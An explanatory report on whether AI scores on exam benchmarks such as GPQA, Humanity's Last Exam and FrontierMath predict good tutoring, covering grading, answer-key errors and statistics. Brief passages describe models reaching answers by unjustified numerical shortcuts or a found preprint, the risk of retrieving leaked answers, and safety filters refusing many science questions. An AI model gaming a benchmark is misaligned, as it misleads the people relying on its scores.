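# Graduate-level exam benchmarks for AI models, and whether high scores predict useful tutoring

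## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Companies that build AI models usually publish the models' scores on hard exams in science, mathematics and law. Each exam is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's score is the share it gets right. The best known include GPQA, MMLU, FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. Schools, parents and students often take a high score as a sign that a model would also teach well. That may be a fair inference, but it needs evidence, because the exams don't measure whether a student learns from the model.

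One chemistry question in Humanity's Last Exam shows a chain-like molecule that, when heated, closes into a set of rings in three steps. The question asks for the type of ring closure at each step, in a prescribed notation. The correct answer is an eight-electron conrotatory closure, then a six-electron disrotatory one, then a [4+2] cycloaddition. The model must also write an explanation, but this does not affect the score because the grader is instructed to "focus only on whether the answers match". The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors published the grading instructions in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

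*TutorBench*, a test of tutoring by Srinivasa, Che and colleagues from the AI data company Scale AI, describes a chemistry problem that is much easier to solve but harder to tutor. A student is working out the voltage of a battery with one silver and one copper electrode. The student has already seen and accepted the answer, 0.80 − 0.34 = 0.46 volts, but wants to know why copper undergoes reduction (gains electrons), and why nobody multiplies the silver reaction by two to match copper's two electrons.

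Repeating "0.46 volts" would earn full marks on an exam but would not help this student. The first query rests on a mistake, since in this battery copper loses electrons and silver gains them. The second is half right. A chemist does double the silver equation to balance the electrons but does not double its voltage, because voltage is energy per unit of charge and does not grow with the amount of silver. A tutor has to notice the swapped roles, which the student mentions as if they were settled fact. The tutor can then correct the mistake outright, or ask which metal pulls more strongly on electrons and let the student find it. Afterwards the tutor should check that the student understands, perhaps with a battery of zinc and copper.

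### Models, benchmarks and graders

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, and then train further to follow instructions, hold a conversation and work through problems. The same model can answer exam questions and tutor students. The main difference between the two jobs is the prompt, the written instructions that come with the task.

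Researchers call an exam benchmark saturated when the best models all score near the maximum, so it no longer distinguishes between them. MMLU became saturated once leading models passed 90%, which is one reason researchers created Humanity's Last Exam.

A tutoring benchmark is a set of teaching situations that each stop where the tutor must respond. The model writes the next reply, which is scored on its quality as teaching. TutorBench has 1,490 of these situations at the level of high school and Advanced Placement courses, and 828 of them include an image, such as a photograph of a student's handwritten work. *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition of good teaching on research on human tutors: a tutor should say nothing false, let students discover the answer, give them the first chance to fix their own mistakes, and avoid overloading them with information.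 Scaffolding is help that lets a learner take the next step without having it done for them. Its opposite is answer leakage, when a tutor gives away the solution the learner should find.

Many benchmarks turn such principles into a number with a rubric, a list of criteria that a reply passes or fails. In TutorBench, experts write a separate rubric for each situation and give each criterion a weight. In one situation, the tutor should give a hint to a student who is stuck on a standard deviation. A reply earns 5 points for explaining why one takes the square root of the variance and 1 for clear formatting, and loses 5 for revealing the final answer. On these criteria alone, a clearly formatted reply with the explanation scores 6, or 1 if it also reveals the answer. The weights therefore reflect a view of teaching, and someone who thought a worked solution was sometimes the best help would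 have chosen different ones.

A model judge, which is a language model that reads the reply and marks each criterion, usually does the grading because people would take too long to grade every new model. Scale Labs' *TutorBench* page reports agreement of 0.78 between the judge and human raters, compared with 0.75 between one human rater and another, on 250 examples. So the judge applies the rubric about as consistently as a person would. But agreement between graders cannot show whether replies that satisfy the rubric help anyone learn.

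Some tests also replace the learner with a simulated student, a language model that a tutor model can teach over many turns at little cost. The choice of simulator affects how well the test can measure tutoring. *DICE* (2026), a tutoring test of this kind, tried three sizes of a small model called Qwen-2.5 on 6,000 problems before any tutoring began. The smallest solved so few that it would have been hard to tell poor tutoring from a student unable to learn, and the largest solved so many that tutoring could add little, so *DICE* used the middle one. This fixes the student's starting level but doesn't show that the simulated student responds to a hint as a child would. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reports that teachers still find simulated students unrealistic in their attentiveness, language and emotions.

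### Three outcomes for the learner

Studies with real people measure different things under the name of "learning" or "performance", which explains much of their apparent disagreement.

Assisted performance is how well a person does while the AI model is available. It is the easiest outcome to raise, since a model can do so just by supplying answers. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) gives the figures from a randomised trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with roughly 1,000 high-school students. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better on practice problems than students without it, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took unaided.

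A learning gain is the improvement in what a person can do without help, measured before and after teaching. In *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), for example, participants took a practice version of the GRE, the admission test for many American graduate schools, spent an hour with a tutor, and then took a second version with new questions and no assistance. The gain is the second score minus the first, in percentage points. The researchers randomized which version each participant took first, so that an easier second test would not be mistaken for learning.

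Some studies skip the test beforehand, compare groups on an unaided test afterwards, and rely on random assignment to make the groups alike at the start. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked through fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first twelve, and then both groups got identical problems without it. The group that started with GPT-5 did worse on these.

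Transfer is the use of what one has learned on a new kind of task, and retention is what remains after time has passed. *StudentBench* does not measure retention, since its final test came in the same session as the tutoring. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), a small study of 55 people, quizzed participants right after a programming session and again 48 hours later. Those who had worked without AI scored higher both times, by about the same margin, so the AI users had apparently learned less initially but did not forget faster. The pattern was different for memory of the code itself. The share of the AI group who could not recall a single line rose from 24% right after the session to 41% two days later, while in the other group it stayed at 4%, or one person.

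Good results on the first outcome can even go with poor results on the others. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a board game scored by the number of discs, out of 64, that a player holds at the end. Players with AI help averaged 27 discs, and players without it averaged 22. Once the help was gone, the researchers found no reliable advantage, and the people who had done best with help tended to do worse alone. Weak players may have followed the model's advice more closely, which would give them good assisted scores and poor unassisted ones even if the help did no damage.

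AI help does not always lower the later score. *AI to Learn 2.0* (2026) compares the Bastani trial with a study of physics undergraduates, in which an AI tutor designed for particular lessons led to higher scores on an immediate test than an active-learning class did. How the model helps seems to matter a lot.

The amount of evidence drops quickly further down this list. Adak and colleagues sorted 88 studies of AI tutoring by the strongest claim each could support. Ten measured learning in real people, and one of those measured transfer or delayed retention. Most of the other 78 judged the quality of the tutoring itself.

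### Effect size

Studies use different tests, so a five-point gain may mean more in one study than in another. An effect size puts gains on a common scale by dividing the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average.

Suppose a tutored class averages 65 on a test, an untutored class averages 60, and the standard deviation is 20 points. The effect size is 5 / 20 = 0.25. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of that size would move a student from the middle of the untutored class to about the 60th percentile of that class.

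The effect size depends on which standard deviation is used as the divisor. Individual gains often vary less than individual scores. If the gains in this example had a standard deviation of 12.5, the same five points would be an effect of 0.40. *StudentBench* divides by the standard deviation of gains, which is about 16.4 percentage points, since 0.25 standard deviations equals 4.09 points. Participants with an AI tutor gained 6.15 points more than participants who watched unrelated videos. That is an effect of roughly 0.38, or between one and two extra correct answers out of 27.

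### Correlation, and what "predicts" can mean

A correlation describes how closely two measures move together, on a scale from −1 to +1. The next example uses five invented models to show how a correlation works and how it can mislead.

| Model | Exam score (%) | Average learning gain (points) | Exam rank | Gain rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 60 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 88 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
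| D | 90 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| E | 92 | 7 | 1 | 3 |

Pearson's correlation uses the actual values and measures how near the points lie to a straight line. With x for the exam score, y for the gain, and a bar for an average, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum (x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2 \sum (y-\bar{y})^2}}$$

which for these models gives 0.95. Spearman's correlation uses only the ranks. When there are no ties, with d for the difference between a model's two ranks and n for the number of models, it is

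$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

and here it gives 0.70. The two differ because models A and B trail so far behind on both measures that they nearly fix the straight line by themselves, whereas the ranks give the disorder at the top its full weight. Five models are also very few. If one shuffled the gain ranks at random, a Spearman correlation of 0.70 or more would turn up in 14 of the 120 possible orders.

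Across all five models in this table, exam scores clearly predict teaching. Someone who knew only the exam scores would correctly expect A to teach worst and B next worst. Among the three leading models, however, the correlation is −0.5 by either formula, so the exam is no guide to which of them teaches better. (Correlations tend to weaken when the cases differ little on one of the measures, an effect statisticians call range restriction.) A buyer usually has to choose between just two models. A school that picked the one with the higher exam score would get the better tutor when choosing between A and D, but the worse one when choosing between D and E.

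Predictive validity is psychologists' term for how well a test score predicts a later outcome. It varies with the cases being compared. Exam scores may correlate strongly with tutoring quality across models ranging from the smallest to the largest, and still be of no use to someone choosing between this year's best two.

The buyer's version is also the hardest to test. *StudentBench* had a little over 2,100 AI-tutored sessions across 13 tutors, or around 165 each. Gains varied so much that 165 sessions give a tutor's average gain only to within about 2.5 points either way. A study of that size could easily miss the two-point difference between D and E, and few tutoring studies are as large.

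### The main positions

One view is that exam scores are a usable guide to tutoring ability because solving and teaching both depend on a general ability. On this view, a model that understands more chemistry and reasons better should also be better at seeing where a student went wrong. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025), for example, found that larger models generally received higher ratings for their teaching than smaller ones, which fits this view. If the view is right, exam scores should also correlate with tutoring quality among the leading models, at least where their scores still differ.

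Others think a model must be able to solve problems to tutor well, but that this ability isn't enough. Scale Labs roughly agrees, writing that the ability to solve problems "alone does not make the models effective tutors". If this is right, a low score should rule a model out as a tutor, but a high score doesn't settle whether it can teach, and we would expect results much like those in the table of invented models.

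The third position is that teaching is a separate skill, which training for correct answers can harm. Adak and colleagues observe that a model trained to be correct will usually give the student the full answer, when a good tutor would often withhold it. Macina and colleagues go further and describe a trade-off between subject expertise and teaching ability, which depends on how far developers have specialised the model for tutoring. If they are right, some of the models with the highest exam scores should be worse at teaching than models with lower scores.

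## What the mathematics and science exams measure

An exam score depends on the model, but also on who wrote the questions, how carefully they checked the answers, and what they counted as correct. MMLU, GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath differ a lot in these ways, yet all three positions start from the score as a fact about the model and differ only over what follows from it. The exams appeared between 2020 and 2025, and the later ones are much harder because models were already scoring well on the earlier ones.

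### MMLU

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, published by Dan Hendrycks, Collin Burns and colleagues in 2020, introduced MMLU, an exam with nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from high-school physics to clinical medicine and professional law. Students gathered the questions from free material on the web, such as practice questions for the GRE and the American medical licensing exam. Of the four exams, MMLU is the closest to the level at which most people want tutoring.

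Each question has four options, so blind guessing earns 25%. GPT-3, the largest model tested, got 43.9%, and UnifiedQA, a smaller model trained specifically to answer questions, got 48.9%. Paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for small online jobs, got 34.5%. The often-quoted expert score of 89.8% is only an estimate, because no group of experts sat the exam. It combines 95th-percentile scores from the real exams, where those were available, with educated guesses for the other subjects.

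MMLU was saturated by 2024, according to Codesota's *Humanity's Last Exam*. A successor, MMLU-Pro, has 12,000 questions with ten options each, which lowers the expected score from guessing to 10%. The best models already score about 91% on it.

### GPQA

David Rein, Betty Li Hou and colleagues released GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) in 2023. They hired people who had a PhD in biology, physics or chemistry, or were working towards one, to write questions, and paid bonuses for questions that experts in the same field got right and people from other fields got wrong. An expert in the field answered each new question and commented on it, the writer revised it, and another expert tried the revised version. Then three people with similar training in other fields tried it, with full access to the web but not to AI models.

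Experts in a question's field scored 65%. People from outside the field scored 34%, although they averaged more than half an hour per question. GPT-4 scored 39%.

Most published scores use only the 198 questions of the Diamond subset. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a leaderboard from a company that tests models, a question qualifies for the subset if the expert validators answered it correctly and at most one of the three non-experts did. Other leaderboards, including Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, print the experts' 65% next to models' Diamond scores. That figure can't be the validators' score on Diamond, which contains only questions they got right. OpenAI later recruited a new group of experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions, and their score of about 70% is a fairer comparison for a model's score.

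One of the public questions on Vals AI's leaderboard shows what earns the point. Two quantum states have lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. Which energy difference would let a physicist clearly tell them apart: 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁹, 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻¹¹ electronvolts? A state that lasts only a short time has no sharp energy. Its energy spreads over a width of roughly ħ/τ, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and τ is the lifetime. For the shorter-lived state that is

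$$\frac{\hbar}{\tau} \approx \frac{6.6\times10^{-16}\ \text{eV s}}{10^{-9}\ \text{s}} = 6.6\times10^{-7}\ \text{eV}$$

and for the other state it is a tenth of that. The gap between the levels has to be larger than these widths, and only 10⁻⁴ electronvolts is.

The prompt tells the model to reason step by step and to finish with a set phrase that names a letter. The grading program searches the reply for that phrase, compares the letter with the key and ignores everything else. Only the argument above would be useful to a student who had asked the question, but a model also gets the point if it reasons that "a bigger gap is easier to see" and picks the biggest number, or if it garbles the physics and still names the right letter.

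The highest score Artificial Analysis lists is 96.3%, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 96.0%. There is little sign that developers inflate their scores on this exam. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared its own runs with the published scores of eight companies' models from 2023 to 2025. No difference was statistically significant, and none reached three points.

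A score can still mislead about what a user will get. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has safety filters that refuse some biology and chemistry questions, and testers can send those questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5's 93.18% on Vals AI's leaderboard includes the older model's answers, and counting refusals as failures cuts the score to about 56%. So the filters stopped more than a third of the questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) found the same rerouting in about 8% of tasks in its wider set of tests, mostly on science questions. Someone studying biochemistry with Fable 5 might often get answers from Opus 4.8 instead.

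### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 questions in over 100 subjects. According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 specialists from more than 500 institutions wrote the questions and competed for a $500,000 prize pool. By Scale Labs' count, 24% of the questions are multiple choice and 14% require the model to read a diagram or figure. Most of the rest require a short answer, which a model compares with the answer key.

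Before human review, the organisers tested each question on several leading models of the day and rejected it if the models could answer it. They kept a multiple-choice question if only one model answered correctly, since that model could have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached human review.

This filter makes the launch scores hard to interpret. The first models tested all scored under 10%, but several of them had served as the filter. The exam contained only questions those models had already missed, so their low scores show little about their ability. Later models had no part in the filtering, so this problem affects their scores less.

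Questions with wrong answer keys also pass the filter more easily than questions with correct ones, because a model "fails" whenever its answer differs from the key, even if the key is wrong. Human reviewers have to catch these errors.

There is no human baseline, since nobody could sit an exam in over 100 specialities. The experts in the abstract's comparison are a large group of people who each know one part of the exam. The abstract also reports poor calibration, meaning the models' stated confidence was a bad guide to whether they were right. The headline score doesn't include calibration, though it would matter a good deal to a learner, because a confident wrong explanation is harder to catch than a hesitant one.

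Scores on this exam are hard to interpret without knowing which tools the model could use. A summary of Anthropic's tests, *Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that its Claude Mythos Preview model scored 56.8% from reasoning alone and 64.7% when it could search the web and run code. The higher score partly measures research skill. Web search also creates a risk of accidental cheating, because people discuss the questions online. Anthropic blocked the sites it knew had such discussions, had another model check the transcripts for retrieved answers, and marked confirmed cases as wrong.

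Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* uses only the 2,158 questions without images. Its highest score is 55.5%, for Claude Fable 5 with the Opus 4.8 fallback. OpenAI's announcement lists scores with tools of 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 57.2% for OpenAI's own GPT-6 Astra. The leading models still score well below 100% on either version, though errors in the answer key may account for some of the gap.

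### FrontierMath

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024 with problems from more than 60 mathematicians. It began with 300 problems in three tiers, which Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes as running from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones that would suit an advanced graduate student. At first, leading models solved less than 2% of the problems.

Epoch added the 50 research-level problems of Tier 4 in July 2025. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that the professors and postdocs who wrote them each did a few weeks of research in their own field, then condensed the result into a problem whose answer a computer could check. The best score at launch was about 5%, and Epoch wrote that some of the problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades.

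There is little data on human performance here either. Epoch estimates that a typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. In 2025 it ran a contest in which teams of mathematicians and strong students had four and a half hours to work on 23 problems. The average team solved 19%, and all the teams together solved about 35%. Specialists with more time would presumably do better.

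The answer format makes guessing nearly useless. The model must submit a short Python function that returns the answer, often a whole number, according to the prompt reproduced in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. It can run code while it works and use up to a million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero. The prompt also includes the instruction "Explain your reasoning to me before submitting an answer", but the explanation earns no points, and the submitted function may not contain comments.

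Most research mathematics consists of proofs, and replacing a proof with a question that has a numerical answer allows shortcuts. A model can work out small cases by computer, spot a pattern and extrapolate without knowing why the pattern holds. Models had solved three Tier 4 problems by the launch, and 量子位 reports that those solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models hadn't justified. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes another case, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro seems to have found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. Finding the preprint was resourceful, but the problem's author didn't know it existed and had set out to test a different ability.

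This has changed somewhat with the newest models. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved by a model, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, but GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to his own.

Epoch keeps all but twelve of the problems private to keep them out of training data, but OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, has exclusive access to part of it. Before the 2026 revision, OpenAI could see all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them, as well as 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems with their solutions. If OpenAI's models had trained on this material, they should do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has than on those whose solutions Epoch held back. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* makes that comparison for GPT-5.2 Pro, and Epoch repeated it for GPT-5.4 Pro.

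| Model and tier | Solved, where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved, where Epoch held them back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

GPT-5.4 Pro's gap on Tiers 1–3 runs in the direction cheating would produce, while its gap on Tier 4 runs in the opposite direction. Epoch found that neither was statistically significant. These results probably rule out a large advantage, but not a small one.

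GPT-6 Astra now scores 97.6% on Tier 4, which has 43 problems after the revision. Two of them are public, and the score corresponds to solving 40 of the 41 private ones. Some reports say that AI has reached 100%, but they count every problem that any model has solved in any run. Each problem is worth 2.4 percentage points, so the scores that OpenAI and 量子位 give for Claude Fable 5, 87.8% and 90.2%, differ by one problem.

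Fable 5 also does no worse on the research problems than on the easier ones. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Mathematicians ordered the tiers by how hard people would find them, but that order now predicts little about which problems will be hard for Fable 5.

### Errors in the answer keys

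A correct answer is marked wrong when the answer key has an error. Such errors are common enough to affect how one interprets the scores.

Aryo Gema, Joshua Leang and colleagues re-checked 5,700 MMLU questions for *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) and called the corrected set MMLU-Redux. They estimated that 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain an error, with a rate of 57% in virology. When they excluded the faulty questions, the models' ranking changed in some subjects. Because of these errors, a model with perfect knowledge would score in the mid-90s, so models that had reached 90% were closer to the highest achievable score than they appeared.

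FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory that builds AI tools for biology, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam in July 2025. It estimated that peer-reviewed research directly contradicts the answer key on about 29% of them. One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the keyed answer is oganesson, a synthetic element of which physicists have made only a handful of atoms, each lasting less than a thousandth of a second or so. FutureHouse partly blamed the review rules, which let reviewers skip fully checking an answer if that would take more than five minutes. The exam's organisers later commissioned their own review of the biology, chemistry and health questions and estimated that about 18% were faulty.

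If errors were that common throughout the exam, a perfect candidate would score between 70% and 85%, and a model at 65% would have little room to improve. The error rate may well be lower in mathematics, which makes up a large part of the exam. Artificial Analysis now also lists HLE-Diamond, a refined and updated set of 1,000 questions.

GPQA was checked more carefully than MMLU, but it still contains mistakes. One worked example in its standard prompt, which Vals AI reproduces, describes dissolving 0.056 grams of iron (a thousandth of a mole) in acid and titrating the solution with 0.02 molar permanganate. Each permanganate ion reacts with five iron ions, so if all the iron dissolves, the first end point should come after 10 millilitres, but the example gives 25. Models aren't scored on this example, which only shows them the format, but the error remained after experts had worked on it.

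FrontierMath had by far the most errors. In January 2026 Epoch AI fixed two Tier 4 problems and a public sample problem with a mistake in its wording. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that several models had been giving the right answer to the sample problem as printed. OpenAI then found more errors than it expected while testing its models. Epoch used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suspect problems, and mathematicians reviewed each one. By May the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Version 2, released on 12 June 2026, corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, for a total of 42%.

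The errors may also explain a forecast that went wrong. In an earlier analysis, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI pooled all its runs and estimated that models of the GPT-5 period would solve less than 70% of the problems, however many attempts they got. If about a third of the problems had fatal errors, one would expect a limit of roughly 70%, since a model can hardly match a wrong answer key except by luck. The exam's errors therefore probably account for some of the models' apparent limit.

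It is less clear whether the corrections changed the ranking on FrontierMath. Epoch keeps the scores for the two versions on separate leaderboards, and its changelog doesn't compare the rankings. There is reason to expect some change, though, because a wrong answer key lowers a model's score only if the model could have solved the problem, so wrong keys affect the strongest models most. When Epoch repaired the grading of one Tier 4 problem in January, GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 gained credit, and these were among the strongest models at the time. With 48 problems, each repair moved a score by about two points.

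Server failures and token limits can also distort scores, as errors in the key do. Epoch has marked problems as failed when a company's servers kept returning errors, which happened on 7% of Tiers 1–3 problems for one early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also raised the token limit tenfold in November 2025, after models kept running out of tokens. Scores from different years may therefore not be comparable, even on the same questions.

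### What the scores can still separate

Vals AI has stopped running GPQA Diamond on new models because it is saturated. Of the 138 entries on its final leaderboard, 26 scored above 90%. How many of those are really different? If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of its score, meaning the typical size of the luck in it, is about

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With p = 0.95 and n = 198 this comes to 1.5 percentage points. The difference between two such models has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a gap has to exceed 4.3 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. More than twenty models on the leaderboard lie within that distance of the top. (The true margin is somewhat smaller, because all the models answer the same questions and tend to miss the same ones.)

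When models score close together, their order changes depending on who runs the test. OpenAI's table puts Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on GPQA Diamond, 95.3% to 94.6%. Vals AI's leaderboard has GPT-5.6 Sol ahead, 95.2% to 94.4%. The exam therefore gives a buyer little basis for choosing between the two models.

OpenAI's table also shows how much the ranking depends on the exam.

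| Model | GPQA Diamond | FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 97.6% | 57.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.3% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | 83.0% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7% | 87.8% | 65.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.7% | 73.2% | 63.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6% | 87.8% | 63.8% |

Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tie on GPQA Diamond, but Fable 5.1 solved six more of the 41 problems on FrontierMath Tier 4. GPT-6 Astra leads on GPQA and FrontierMath but has the lowest of the four models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam. That exam has 2,500 questions, so the gap is too wide to be due to chance, although the companies' tools and blocklists may differ. Because the rankings change from exam to exam, anyone claiming that exam scores predict good teaching should specify which exam they mean.

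Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the classic exam as one that contains only text, takes an expert a few hours at most, is easy to grade, and is something expert humans do better than models. It argues that no benchmark can keep all four properties and still be hard for the best models, so its builders have to give up at least one. They could add images. When Epoch's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the manual first used each part, the top models scored about 40%. Or they could accept answers that are hard to grade and use the judges who already evaluate people's work, as when the official graders of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad marked AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones. Epoch's other suggestions for this approach include law review articles and short stories. Tutoring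 would also fit, since teachers already assess one another's lessons.

Google has already largely stopped reporting scores on these exams. Google DeepMind's results table for its Gemini 4 models includes none of the four and lists only two of its 17 benchmarks under science and mathematics.

Harder problems don't necessarily reveal differences between models. For Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the mathematician Thomas Bloom picked 68 important unsolved problems associated with Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other four models solved none, so the benchmark separates those four no better than GPQA does.

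The mathematics benchmark First Proof also takes explanation into account. As Adamczewski and Bloom describe in *FrontierMath Erdős*, thirty expert referees reviewed 39 proofs by AI systems much as a journal would, assessing each proof's novelty and exposition as well as its correctness. But the referees were specialists, and a proof that is clear to a specialist can still be useless to a beginner.

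A high score shows that a model can usually answer a self-contained question with one right answer. The ability is real, since leaked answers can't account for GPT-6 Astra's results on two previously unsolved Erdős problems. For a school, this means that a model near the top of GPQA will seldom get the science wrong at the level its pupils need. It will still make some mistakes, and not always on the questions that the school curriculum treats as hard. Epoch's staff found in May 2026 that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly missed one question from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, although people fall for that question too.

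Two models that tie on a saturated exam can still differ widely in other abilities. In OpenAI's table, Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 1.6 points higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on GPQA Diamond. But on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long technical jobs at a computer's command line, Fable 5.1 scores 55.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 19.1%. GPQA Diamond scores are too close to the maximum to reflect a gap that large. The two models may differ as much in tutoring, in either direction, and no one could tell from their GPQA scores alone.

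## What the law exams measure

Law exams often can't use an answer key, as science and mathematics exams can, because their questions don't always have one right answer. Two students can reach opposite conclusions about the same dispute and both earn high marks, because most of the marks are for argument: finding the legal question in the facts, stating the rule, applying it, and answering the other side's best point. In Germany, candidates have a right to this latitude. An examiner may not mark a solution as wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues it consistently, as Nagl (2026) explains in *SoK*, a review of how people and models grade law exams.

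Graders of such answers disagree a lot. Nagl cites a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors marked the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's marks had a reliability of 0.58, where 1 is perfect, while the average of all 17 reached 0.96. In a German practice exam, 15 or 16 people marked each script on an 18-point scale, and a script's highest and lowest marks were 6.5 points apart on average.

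The right answer also depends on place and date. Until 2018, Indian courts could choose whether to order someone who broke a contract to carry it out. An act that year made such orders the normal remedy. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tests chatbots on this area of law because older material supports the older answer. OpenAI's o3 model similarly lost marks on a University of Maryland administrative law exam, according to TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025). It didn't account for the Supreme Court having overruled *Chevron*, the decision that required courts to defer to government agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes.

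### Four legal benchmarks

MMLU avoids the grading problem by using only multiple-choice questions. *LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) counts 1,970 legal questions in it, mostly on US law. Developers usually publish one MMLU score for all subjects, which gives little information about performance on law. If every question counts equally, a model could score 90% overall with only 70% on law and 93% on everything else.

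*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) is a set of 162 smaller tasks assembled with the help of lawyers and legal scholars. In some, the model must decide whether a fact raises a particular legal issue. In others, it must recall a rule, apply it, predict an outcome, interpret a clause or identify an argument's function. Most have short answers that a program can check against a key.

Even here, a single accepted answer can be awkward. Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026) gives the example "Where in the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure are notice requirements described?" The accepted answer is Rule 4, which covers the first notice of a lawsuit. Two of the models cited Rule 5, which covers papers served later, and got no credit, though one of them also mentioned Rule 4 as the rule for serving a summons. A law teacher might well have asked which kind of notice the question meant.

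LegalBench, like GPQA Diamond, barely separates the leading models. In October 2026 Claude Fable 5 led Vals AI's LegalBench leaderboard with 88.6%, and the model in tenth place had 87.0%. GPT-4 Turbo, from 2023, has 80.5%. Newer models don't reliably do better. GPT-5.2 scores 82.8%, about three points less than GPT-5.

Fan and colleagues built LEXam from 340 law exams that the University of Zurich set between 2016 and 2023. The exams are in German or English and cover Swiss, European and international law. LEXam contains 2,841 open questions and 4,696 multiple-choice questions. For each open question, three model judges compare the reply with the professor's model answer and deduct marks for errors such as invented statutes. The lowest of the three marks counts, which limits the effect if one judge favours a model from its own family. GPT-5 came first with 70.2 out of 100, followed by Gemini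 2.5 Pro with 67.4.

To check the judges, Fan and colleagues had three legally trained experts mark 50 answers. The experts' marks differed by about two points out of ten. When the researchers compared the panel of judges with each expert in turn, the panel came closer to the average of the other two experts on 34 to 37 of the 50 answers. But the researchers had tuned the judges' instructions to reward the structure of the professor's own answer, so a reply that takes a different but equally good approach might lose marks. Nagl found no study that had tested an automatic grader on such replies.

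LEXam's multiple-choice questions show how much a score depends on format. A question lists up to five legal statements and asks which combination of them is correct. Five statements allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations. When the researchers offered four of these as options, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 69% right, and when they offered all 32 it got 36%. With every combination on offer, the model has to judge all five statements correctly. If its errors are independent, 36% corresponds to about 81% on each statement, since

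$$0.813^5 \approx 0.36$$

So the same model can appear to know 81%, 69% or 36% of the same legal material. On the version with 16 options, GPT-5.2 scores highest at 52.5%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 52.4%, compared with 6% for guessing.

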